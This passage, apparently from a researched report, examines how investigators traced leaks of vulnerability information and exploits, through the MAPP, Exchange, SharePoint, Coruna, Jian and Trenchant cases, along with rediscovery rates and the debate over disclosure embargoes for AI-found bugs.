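The public evidence is weaker for the next step, from Microsoft to MAPP, because a Microsoft employee could have leaked a program with the same label. Auriemma thought the leak had probably happened when Microsoft sent the material to its partners, but had some doubts. Wee, writing for Microsoft in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, then strengthened the case by saying that the published code appeared to match what MAPP partners had received.

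Microsoft has never publicly explained how it narrowed the list of partners to one company. In May, Wee's *MAPP Update Taking Action to Decrease Risk of Information Disclosure* announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft removed it from the programme. The announcement gives no evidence for singling out DPTech. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, Microsoft would not comment on its discussions with the company, and the reason for the leak remained unknown. SecurityWeek could not reach DPTech.

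Nothing public suggests that the label was unique to DPTech's copy. If every partner received the same file, the label could only narrow the search to those with access to Microsoft's version. Microsoft may have identified DPTech through a canary (a slight difference in each partner's file), download records, or an admission by the company. Only an admission would also have identified a partner that had described the flaw without sharing the file.

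### 2021: two sources for one flaw

In October 2020 the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE began examining Microsoft Exchange, a mail server that many organisations run themselves. Orange Tsai, a DEVCORE researcher, found a flaw that let an outsider get past the login and act as an administrator. Tsai then found that combining it with a second flaw, which let an administrator write a file anywhere on the server, gave an attacker control of the machine. DEVCORE called the combination ProxyLogon.

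The main dates come from DEVCORE's *ProxyLogon* (2021), Tsai's later account, and press and security-company reports:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early January | Attackers use the first flaw to read people's email |
| 5 January | DEVCORE sends Microsoft a description and a working exploit |
| 12 January | Microsoft tells DEVCORE it knows of no collision |
| 23 February | Microsoft sends a proof of concept to about 80 MAPP partners |
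| 28 February | Attackers are planting remote-control code on servers |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patch, a week earlier than planned |
| 4 March | DEVCORE confirms that attackers have used the exploit it sent to Microsoft |

The security company Volexity discovered the January attacks. Tsai (2021), in *A New Attack Surface on MS Exchange Part 1*, judged that the attackers had found the first flaw independently. They had used it through a different part of Exchange, with two other vulnerabilities that Tsai did not know, and had not used DEVCORE's second flaw. Tsai had worried from the start that someone else would find the first flaw, because it was simple and lay in code that handles requests early. Tsai believed that anyone who reviewed Exchange's security carefully would notice the weak area.

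Independent discovery is the simpler explanation, although the different method does not prove it. Thieves who had DEVCORE's exploit might still have chosen another method if they wanted only to read email. But they would have had to steal details of the flaw from DEVCORE or Microsoft and rework the attack within days of the report, if not before it. MAPP could not have been the source, since Microsoft did not send the proof of concept to partners until seven weeks later.

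When Microsoft answered on 12 January, it knew of no one else who had the flaw, although attackers had already been using it for days. A developer that checks for collisions by looking through the reports it has received can miss some, because spies who find a flaw have no reason to report it.

In the late-February attacks, however, DEVCORE recognised its own exploit. It looked for a leak on its own side and found no sign of one. Its timeline does not list the features it recognised, so outsiders cannot check this match as easily as the 2012 label. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* (2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that investigators also saw a resemblance between some tools in the second wave of attacks and the code Microsoft had sent to partners.

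The dates fit a leak from MAPP. Microsoft distributed the code exactly two weeks before the planned patch date of 9 March, and the attacks followed within five days. The dates would also fit a leak by someone at Microsoft, or a theft from DEVCORE that its investigation missed.

Researchers at the security company ESET found that several groups had the same or a similar exploit, some before the patch was out. Help Net Security lists three theories: someone was selling the exploit, its makers shared it, or one organisation supplied all the groups. All three are about how the exploit spread among attackers, so the first copy could still have leaked from a MAPP partner.

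Attackers often leave a web shell, a small program that lets them send commands later, on a server. Many web shells accept commands only with a key that works like a password. White (2021), an analyst at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 81 files from attacked Exchange servers that people had uploaded to a public malware-checking site. Seven used the key "orange". The first dated from 28 February, within minutes of two attacks with the most common key, and White thought it might come from a test or an attack carried out by hand. The analysis shows when attackers used the key but not where they got it. The key matches Orange Tsai's first name, which could suggest that it was left over from DEVCORE's code, but White did not compare it with that code.

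Microsoft came to suspect at least two Chinese partners, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025). It did not name them publicly.

### 2025: an attack on the day of the last notice

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, demonstrated an attack on it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that ZDI runs, and won $100,000. Microsoft prepared a patch for 8 July. According to Babu's Reuters report *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*, MAPP partners received notice on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first apparent attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July.

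The three notices came 14 days, five days and one day before the patch. These match the programme's notice periods of up to two weeks for a smaller group, five days for the middle tier and 24 hours for most partners, so each notice may have gone to a different group. If so, the last group had at most a day to turn the information into an attack, while the first had almost two weeks. The dates would fit a leak from the first or second group more easily, though a recipient with working code would not have needed long. Even the first group may not be small, since about 80 partners received the Exchange code two weeks ahead in 2021.

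Dustin Childs, head of threat awareness at ZDI, told Reuters that the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the exploits. This is a reasonable inference because the flaws had gone weeks without any known use, and attackers then tried to exploit them just before the patch would have made them less useful. The Wire China reports that experts also found it suspicious that several groups were attacking at once. Microsoft named two that it links to the Chinese state, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third based in China, Storm-2603.

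Childs did not claim to know which company was responsible, but thought it reasonable to speculate that it was in the same region as many of the attacks. This second inference is weaker, because a company anywhere could have sold the information to a Chinese group or had it stolen by one. ZDI had also known about the flaw since the contest, so it belongs in the access set along with Viettel, Microsoft and the partners.

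The timing evidence covers only the first attempts in the campaign. More than 400 organisations were eventually breached, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, but much of the damage came after the patch of 8 July. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that this patch fixed the flaws only partially, and Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July. Storm-2603 began using the flaws on 18 July to spread ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. By then, attackers could have learned to exploit the flaws by studying the first patch. A leak is still one possible explanation for the attempts on 7 July, before the patch was released.

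The attackers may instead have found a way into SharePoint independently. The contest had shown publicly in May that a break-in was possible, and seven weeks was long enough for others to look for a way. According to Microsoft, Violet Typhoon persistently scans its targets for weaknesses. Independent discovery would not explain why the attempts began when they did, but the timing could be a coincidence, and the first attempts that Microsoft detected may not have been the first made. Someone could also have stolen the details from any organisation that had them.

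The leaks may also have come through reporting required by Chinese law. A 2021 regulation requires companies to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovering them, and Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, found that China's foreign intelligence service can see those reports. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP, of which 12 also worked with a flaw database run by the same service. A partner might therefore have passed on Microsoft's information because it believed the law required it to, and hackers might have received it from the state. If several partners did so, there would be no single leaker to identify.

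Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) first reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible MAPP leak. In August a company spokesperson, David Cuddy, said only that there were several working theories about the cause. Satter's Reuters article, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, reported that Microsoft would not disclose the status of its investigation. By December 2026, no one appears to have publicly identified a responsible partner or confirmed that a partner leaked the flaws.

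### Less detail or later notice

Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme. Claims Journal reports that, from July 2025, partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Microsoft said it would send them a more general written description at the same time as the patch, whereas they had previously received information at least 24 hours ahead. Microsoft's current rules, which are undated, still withhold the code but give these companies general information six hours before the patch, so Microsoft may have adjusted the terms after August.

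*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the decision appears to confirm a leak to Beijing. But Microsoft would also have had good reason to make the change if it only suspected a leak or feared a future one. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, remain on Microsoft's list of partners.

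Microsoft reduced the detail and delayed the notice together, so the change itself cannot show how much each contributes. They protect customers in different ways:

| What a partner leaks | Days before the patch | At the same time as the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Attackers can adapt it at once, and no customer has the fix | Attackers can adapt it at once, but customers can start installing the fix |
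| A general description | Attackers must build an exploit, but no customer has the fix | Attackers must build an exploit, and can study the patch for help |

Sending information later and sending descriptions instead of code would have affected the three cases differently. In 2012 the leaked code appeared in public after the patch, so sending it later might not have prevented the leak. If Microsoft had sent only a description, DPTech would not have had Microsoft's program to pass on. In 2021, if a partner was the source, either measure could have helped. The attackers would have had to write their own exploit if partners had received no code, and they could not have used MAPP's information in February if partners had been notified only on the day of the patch.

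In 2025, the timing of disclosure to partners would have mattered more than whether they received code. A partner given only a description on 24 June would still have had 13 days to build an exploit or pass the insight to someone who could, whereas one given full code on 8 July could not have caused an attack on 7 July. Withholding code also protects less now that AI agents can rebuild many proofs of concept from descriptions. A capable agent might be able to do this with even six hours' notice, but attackers would have little time to use the result before the patch appears.

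Critics had proposed both remedies after the Exchange attacks. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of flaws, suggested returning to MAPP's original 24 hours' notice. Security Conversations argued that Microsoft should not send exploit code to a secretive group of partners before customers could get a fix.

Giving partners a description instead of code makes tracing harder, because a leaked description would give investigators no packet or label to match. Later notice helps tracing by making timing more useful. If attackers use a flaw the day before a group of partners hears about it, MAPP's notice to that group cannot be the source. But later notice also gives honest partners less time to protect their customers, and without the code they lose an easy way to test whether their protection works.

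The change covers only some partners. A company in a country without a reporting law can still learn about vulnerabilities five days ahead and may receive code, so the change would not affect a leaker there.

### How much the traces established

| Case | What matched | What investigators inferred | How far attribution got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Remote Desktop | Auriemma's packet and Microsoft's label | The code had leaked through MAPP | Microsoft named DPTech, without publishing its evidence |
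| January 2021, Exchange | The first flaw, but not the method | Independent discovery | Not needed, if Tsai was right |
| February 2021, Exchange | DEVCORE's exploit | A possible leak from a partner | Microsoft suspected at least two partners but named none |
| July 2025, SharePoint | The flaws and the dates of the notices | A possible leak from a partner | No partner named |

A copied artifact was not enough to identify a leaker. In February 2021 attackers apparently used DEVCORE's exploit almost unchanged, but this only narrowed the source to a group that included DEVCORE, Microsoft and about 80 partners. In 2012 the public evidence narrowed the source about as far, and Microsoft needed more to identify DPTech. If DPTech had written its own program from Microsoft's explanation, Auriemma would have had no packet to recognise, and an exploit appearing two days after the patch might have seemed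 unremarkable.

The SharePoint case is the closest of the three to a leaked insight, although someone may well have leaked code. Microsoft has not published a comparison of the attackers' exploit with the material it sent to partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether a partner passed on code, described the flaw or did nothing wrong.

These cases probably make leaks seem more likely to be discovered than they are. Each began with something conspicuous, either code on a public website or attacks on many organisations close to the release of a patch. If a partner had described a flaw to one careful buyer, who then used it against a few targets, there might never have been an investigation.

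## Exploits that were stolen, copied or resold

Microsoft could list the companies that had received its code before an attack. When a spy agency's or contractor's exploit turns up in someone else's attacks, outside investigators usually have no such list and must work mostly from the code. They have sometimes shown that two groups' exploits had a common source by comparing the code with older code, but they have had much less success in showing how it got from one group to the other.

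### Coruna and Operation Triangulation

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones. Its 23 exploits combine into five complete ways of taking over a phone, and it works on versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Visiting a web page that carries the kit can be enough to infect a vulnerable phone.

Google saw three groups use Coruna in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it in targeted attacks. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones regardless of location.

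Google recognised the kit each time by its code, which disguised text and numbers in an unusual way and delivered the same exploits. This is strong evidence that all three groups had the same kit, but it does not show how they got it. Google says the route is unclear but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. On one site, the criminals mistakenly used a debug version of the kit, which helped the analysts because it still contained the developers' own names for the exploits and, apparently, for the kit itself.

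Different parts of the kit probably had different authors. Google judged that native English speakers had written the comments in the exploits. The program the criminals finally installed on victims' phones logged its activity in Chinese and searched for cryptocurrency wallets, which Google would not expect of a surveillance company's product. An investigator who recovered only that program might have looked for the exploits' developers in the wrong country.

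Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws already known from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the campaign in 2023 after noticing suspicious traffic from phones on its own office Wi-Fi. At first, Kaspersky said the shared flaws did not prove shared authorship. Kaspersky's *Coruna* points out that the details of both flaws had long been public and that other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code, so Coruna's developers could have done the same.

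Kaspersky changed its view after examining the kit itself. Some of the web addresses in Google's report still worked, so Kaspersky's analysts could download and decrypt every component. Coruna has five exploits for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and one of them is an updated version of the Triangulation exploit.

The updated exploit checked for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023. It could not have worked on a phone with either, because Apple had already fixed the flaws in a test version of iOS 16.5. Kaspersky found the explanation in the other four kernel exploits, which shared the same source code (the text programmers write, which software turns into a runnable program). The newer exploits needed the checks, and when the developers rebuilt the whole set, the checks went into the old exploit too.

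Coruna's developers very probably had the Triangulation source code. Someone working from public descriptions would have had no reason to reproduce Triangulation's code, and it would have been hard to rebuild the exploit as part of a larger set from a captured finished copy alone. Boris Larin, a researcher at Kaspersky, concluded that the original developers had kept extending the code, and IT-Online reports that the company is confident that the kernel exploits in both campaigns have the same author. Continued work by the original developers is the simplest explanation, but someone else could have bought or stolen the source code and made the later changes.

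Kaspersky's analysis does not name a country or company as Coruna's developer. iVerify, a security company that had tracked the kit separately, attributes it to the United States in *Coruna Exploit* (2026) and says someone later leaked or stole it and resold it. Two former employees of L3Harris, a US defence contractor, told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*.

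Both former employees knew about the company's iPhone hacking tools, so they may have recognised things that outside analysts could not. But the public cannot check their account, unlike Kaspersky's, which other analysts with the same files can check. If the former employees are right, they have identified one of Coruna's makers. That would not show who leaked the kit, or whether that person worked for the maker, a customer or a reseller.

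Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes another iPhone exploit kit that, like Coruna, had several users. Several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025. If many groups can obtain the same exploits, finding them in two attacks is weak evidence that the same attacker carried out both.

### Buckeye and the Equation Group's backdoor

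Researchers use the name Equation Group for a team of hackers widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the team's tools, and it released a large final batch in April 2017. Anyone could copy the tools once they were published, but two investigations found that Chinese groups had used versions of some of them earlier.

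*Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes an attack on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. A group known as Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor that lets attackers send further code to a computer they have broken into. The Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar more than a year after the attack.

Unlike the version of DoublePulsar that the Shadow Brokers released, Buckeye's appeared to support newer releases of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the backdoor's original authors might have added. Along with the early date, this suggests that Buckeye had its own source for the backdoor.

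Buckeye delivered the backdoor with an exploit tool called Bemstour, which combined two Windows flaws. Two Equation Group exploits also used one of these flaws, but each got the other information it needed in a different way. Bemstour therefore seems to be at least partly a reimplementation. If Buckeye had used it to deliver a different program, the main link to the Equation Group would have been one shared flaw, and Symantec could not easily have ruled out independent discovery.

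Symantec thought the technical evidence best supported the theory that Buckeye captured network traffic from an Equation Group attack and built its own version of the tools from it. Symantec also considered that Buckeye might have got into a poorly protected Equation Group server, or that an insider might have supplied the tools.

Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the software that manages DoublePulsar and other Equation Group tools, so Symantec concluded that Buckeye probably had only a few of those tools. That would make sense if Buckeye's tools were copied from a recorded attack, because an attacker sends the backdoor to the victim but doesn't need to send the software that controls the attack. But an insider could also have handed over only a few tools, or a thief could have found a server that held only a few. Symantec says it remains unknown how Buckeye got the tools.

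Buckeye appeared to stop operating in mid-2017, but its exploit tool and its version of DoublePulsar remained in use until at least September 2018, alongside different malware. Although the code was recognisable in both periods, Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had changed the rest of its tools or given these two to another group.

### How Jian revealed its source

Itkin and Cohen (2021), researchers at the security company Check Point, had more code to compare. *The Story of Jian* examines an exploit that gives an attacker with limited access to a Windows computer full control of it. The US defence company Lockheed Martin had caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to a Chinese group, APT31.

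Itkin and Cohen named the exploit Jian. They took an unusual table of settings from its code and searched for other files containing it. They found two Equation Group files among the tools that the Shadow Brokers had published. One was EpMe, an exploit from 2013 that used the same flaw as Jian.

Itkin and Cohen considered independent discovery before comparing the exploits in detail. The comparison pointed to copying, and some of the features also showed who had copied whom:

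| Feature | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Both exploits arrange the same fake objects identically in memory | Only the links between the objects matter, so another developer could have arranged them differently |
| Both use the same arbitrary values, including a window named "h" and a meaningless two-character string | The flaw does not require any of these values |
| Older Equation Group exploits, going back to 2008, also name their windows "h" | The name was an Equation Group habit |
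| Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw | EpMe shares this code with another Equation Group exploit that does work on Windows 2000 |
| Jian changes the numbering of Windows updates but leaves a later check unchanged | Someone seems to have altered existing code without fully understanding it |
| Jian contains a message about an "overflow" | The flaw is of a different kind, so whoever added the message may have misunderstood it |

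Itkin and Cohen rebuilt EpMe's code and changed the arbitrary values, and the exploit still worked. The values are therefore the same sort of evidence as the unnecessary 700-millisecond pause in the fictional file-sharing case. Colleagues who knew Chinese, Korean and Japanese could not make sense of the two-character string. Both groups might have copied an unknown third exploit, but Itkin and Cohen found no trace of one and thought this unlikely.

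Matching values show that the exploits are related, but not which came first. The dates suggest that the Equation Group's did, because the exploit inside Jian appears to date from October 2014, the year after EpMe. Developers can falsify file dates, though, so the leftover Windows 2000 code is valuable as separate evidence. The Equation Group had a use for that code in another exploit, while Itkin and Cohen found no sign that APT31 ever had a use for it.

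Microsoft had correctly identified APT31 as the attacker using Jian, but the Equation Group had developed the original exploit. Jian came inside several layers of protective code that Itkin and Cohen otherwise found only in malware linked to Chinese groups. The exploit and the code around it therefore pointed to different organisations, much as Coruna's exploits and final program did.

Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the actual exploit files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. APT31 might have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target or another organisation whose network APT31 was also watching, or it might have broken into the Equation Group's own systems. The files would have been the same in each case, so comparing code could not show which had happened. Itkin and Cohen do not list an insider as a possibility, but comparing code could not rule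 one out either.

Check Point Research's later *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group's Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) is no more specific about how APT31 got the exploit. It calls Jian "heavily inspired by" the original and concludes only that Jian's developers had obtained early access by some means other than the Shadow Brokers. If APT31 had written its own exploit from an understanding of the flaw, it probably would not have included the arbitrary values and the Windows 2000 code.

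### Peter Williams and the Trenchant inquiry

Trenchant, a division of L3Harris, sells exploits and other hacking tools to the US government and its allies. In October 2024 the FBI warned the company that some of its code had reached a foreign broker, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant had an advantage over the investigators of Coruna and Jian because it could compare the broker's goods with its own products. It confirmed that the broker was selling a component of one of them.

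Trenchant therefore knew which product had leaked, and it started an internal inquiry. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), drawing on court documents, reports that Peter Williams, the new general manager, oversaw the investigator. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the company's secure network, although a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

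In February 2025 Williams told a developer over a video call that Trenchant suspected them of working for another firm. The company suspended the developer and later dismissed them. The developer learned from colleagues that the company also suspected them of stealing Chrome exploits. The developer denied this to TechCrunch, saying they had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. If that is true, the developer was not in the access set for the code they were suspected of stealing.

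Williams, the seller, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and a US judge sentenced him in February 2026 to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury named as Operation Zero. Prosecutors said he had stood by while the company blamed a subordinate for what Williams had done.

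Williams had removed details that pointed to himself or Trenchant before sending the code, but the company still recognised the component it found. It could not tell from this which of the people with access had taken the component. Analysing the coding style would not have identified the thief either, however well such methods work in the laboratory. Williams had apparently written some of what he sold, but the style would have been the same if a colleague had stolen the same files.

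Resale made the leak harder to trace. Williams learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that, according to US officials, Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Investigators who found the code with the South Korean broker could have spent months looking for an employee who had dealt with that broker, when Williams had dealt with Operation Zero.

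In August 2025, FBI agents showed Williams evidence from the sales: receipts for cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts with the broker and proof that he had used anonymous email accounts. He then confessed. The public accounts do not explain what first led the FBI to suspect him. Williams had unusually broad access to the secure network, including its activity logs, so he could have copied the tools unnoticed. But that access alone would not have proved that he had done it.

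Former employees link Trenchant to the Coruna kit, but the public court records do not establish that Williams's sales led to its spread. Prosecutors have referred to the components only as Items 1 to 8, without identifying the software they attacked. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case.

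Payment records and contracts could have identified Williams even if he had sold only written descriptions of the flaws. But Trenchant might never have started an inquiry if its own code had not reached a broker.

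## How often others find the same flaw

Trenchant began its inquiry because a broker was selling code that the company recognised as its own. When only an insight leaks, investigators have no code to recognise, and the flaw may be the only match. That match is weaker evidence of a leak the more often people outside the access set find such flaws without help.

If outsiders find 1 in 100 flaws within six weeks of the first discovery, an attack on the fictional file-sharing server after six weeks would be unusual without a leak, and the developer would have good reason to look for a leaker. If outsiders find 1 in 3, they will find many of the same flaws as the developer even if every vetted user keeps quiet. An investigator would have to weigh that rate against the chance that a vetted user leaked.

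### Estimates from before AI tools

The best-known estimates date from 2017, when researchers and officials were debating whether governments should keep software flaws for spying or have them fixed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that the rate mattered because a government has little reason to have a flaw fixed if other people rarely find the same one.

Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studied flaws that private researchers had found and kept secret. The collection contained more than 200 zero-days, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero Day Software Vulnerabilities Lifespan Almost Seven Years*, and covered 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart worked out how many of these flaws someone else had since found and made public. CyberScoop gives the results for three periods:

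| Time | Share that others had found and disclosed |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| 1 year | 5.7% |
| 14 years | 40% |

The 90-day figure is imprecise because 0.87% of a collection this size is only about two flaws. The 14-year figure is lower than the yearly rate suggests. If outsiders had found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, they would have found about 56% after 14 years. Some flaws may be much harder to find than others.

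Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 flaws reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They looked for signs that separate people had reported the same flaw, such as entries developers had merged as duplicates. They estimated that at least two people independently find 15 to 20% of such flaws within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

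The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. A group that keeps flaws secret for use in attacks wants them to last, so it has reason to prefer ones that others are likely to miss. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in some of the most closely examined software. Companies often pay for reports of flaws in such software, and many people search the same code.

The teams also counted different events. Ablon's slides on the RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, define a collision as a flaw that someone else both discovers and discloses. If a second spy agency found one of the flaws in RAND's data and kept it secret, the study would have missed it. Herr and colleagues would have missed a silent finder too, and their method gave later finders little time because developers usually fix a flaw soon after the first report. Both estimates therefore probably understate how many people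 know about a flaw.

The difference would matter a great deal to a developer with many findings. If the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May 2026 all stayed unpatched for a year, then even without any leak, outsiders would find and disclose about 30 of them at RAND's rate, or between 80 and 106 at the rate from Herr and colleagues.

An average can also hide extreme cases. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, the blogger Jericho describes a 2009 Windows flaw that at least six researchers found independently, including people at Adobe, the security company Fortinet and the Zero Day Initiative. Jericho, who has written and spoken about such repeat discoveries for more than 25 years, points out that these are only the known finders. Others may have found the flaw and kept it for their own attacks.

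### Duplicate reports in 2026

In 2026 the maintainers of several open-source projects began to see many more duplicate bug reports. Willy Tarreau, a long-time maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that the kernel's private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, but was receiving five to ten a day by spring 2026, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every day, he also saw two people report the same bug after finding it with the same or slightly different tools, which was new. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the project's guide to reporting flaws, now warns that several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day".

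Other maintainers described similar experiences on oss-security, a public mailing list. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel's security team replied that duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a kernel fix (Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

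In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, a program that lets Linux and Windows computers share files, gave the only rough percentage. He estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. The false reports had not overlapped in this way. That makes sense, because anyone searching the code can find a real flaw, while an AI model's mistakes may vary from one search to the next.

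Bagnall's estimate is higher than the one from Herr and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable because Bagnall gave no time limit or count of reports. Some of the increase may also come from people who would once have found nothing but can now run a capable model on famous code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, researchers were using the same AI tools on the same code and could not see what others had already sent to the private list.

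Some of the duplicates also arrived after a fix was public, so they don't show that outsiders could have found the flaw during the embargo. The kernel guide notes that many reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed, and Tom's Hardware reports that maintainers often had to direct people to fixes from weeks earlier. Lang's and Kroah-Hartman's accounts are better evidence because the duplicates they describe arrived before the embargo ended or the fix was ready.

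Even those duplicates came from people who report what they find. Attackers may search different software with other tools, and they may stay silent, as the spies who attacked Exchange in January 2021 did. If they use the same public models on the same code, they probably find many of the same flaws. But nobody can estimate the overlap from a list of reports, because it leaves out the people who most interest an investigator.

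The rates for Linux and Samba may also be far too high for less popular software. Both are open source and widely used, so anyone can search them for flaws and many people have a reason to. Perhaps no one else has searched a closed-source booking system that a few hospitals use. If an attack used a flaw in that system, the investigator would have more reason to suspect a leak.

In the oss-security discussion, an account called ROI AI doubted that duplicates were common, saying it had sent about a dozen reports to a major project without anyone calling them duplicates. A dozen reports to one project are weak evidence. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without answering. Bachmeyer also suspected that the account was itself an AI promoting a product.

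### Public flaws and private reproducers

The discussion had begun in April, when the maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote of being tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws that people find with language models. Bachmeyer set out the case for doing so. Working in secret can delay the patch. Maintainers accept this delay to keep attackers from learning of the flaw, but they cannot know who else has run the same model on the same code. If an attacker has also found the flaw, the embargo delays the fix without keeping the flaw secret from the person most likely to use it.

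The Linux kernel project has adopted a rule based on a version of this argument. Anyone who uses AI to find a bug must treat the bug as public, but must not publish the reproducer (the program or steps that trigger it). Maintainers can ask for the reproducer privately. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, endorsed the approach and wrote that bugs found with AI were "pretty much by definition not secret."

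The rule allows a description of the flaw to be made public but keeps the reproducer private. This protects users less than it would have a few years ago, because AI agents can now rebuild many reproducers from a description. It still keeps ready-made code from people who have neither the skill nor the tools to write their own.

It is less clear how public such reports become. The kernel guide says they will go to a public list, but its instructions for AI assistants say to send the report and reproducer only to maintainers, and the patch to both maintainers and the list. The guide also tells people to report a bug privately if they are unsure whether it is a security problem.

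The kernel's security team prefers to release a fix for a bug that is still secret as soon as the fix is ready. It will wait up to seven days after the release process starts, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that companies can test the fix and install it on large numbers of machines. These periods are much shorter than the industry's customary 90 days, but they start only once a fix exists, whereas the 90 days usually start when the finder reports the bug to the software's developer.

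Bagnall defended coordination for a different reason. Language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone can install the fix at the same time. If one company publishes a patch a week before another, attackers can study that patch and attack the other company's customers. How much this matters depends on how people update their software. Some workstations update automatically, while engineers may spend months planning an upgrade to a large cloud system.

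ROI AI argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, whereas public ones pressure them and help attackers. It accepted that developers could work on a fix in public if they left out sensitive details, which is close to the kernel's rule. Alan Coopersmith, another participant, said three projects that make servers for the internet's address system (BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS) seemed to share the kernel's view. Samba was carrying on more or less as before.

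Both sides could be right. An embargo may do little to keep a flaw secret from a capable attacker and still help companies release their patches together. But a developer trying to trace a leak depends on the secrecy. Once a description of the flaw is on a public list, the access set includes everyone who reads the list, and an attacker who uses the flaw may have received nothing from a vetted user.

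### Dirty Frag: an exploit without a leak

An outsider can also learn of a secret flaw from its fix. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious Linux kernel flaw, which Kim called Dirty Frag, to the kernel's security team. The people involved agreed to keep it secret until 12 May, but the fix appeared in the kernel's public code before then.

According to Jericho, the researcher Brad Spengler posted a link to the fix without comment. Spengler often does this when the description of a change doesn't mention the security flaw it repairs. Another researcher, known as _SiCk, followed the link, worked out the flaw and wrote an exploit. _SiCk published it on 7 May under the name Copy Fail 2, which briefly made it look like a different flaw. Kim announced that the embargo had been broken and released the technical details with a working exploit.

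_SiCk said the information came from the public fix, not from an insider. This account is plausible because others had noticed the fix before _SiCk published. If it is true, no member of the embargo leaked the flaw, but the discovery was not quite independent, because _SiCk worked from a fix that the kernel's developers had made public.

An exploit appeared five days before the embargo was due to end, so an investigator who knew only the dates could easily have wrongly accused someone on the list of members. To avoid this, the investigator would have to check when the fix first appeared in public code rather than rely on the planned disclosure date.

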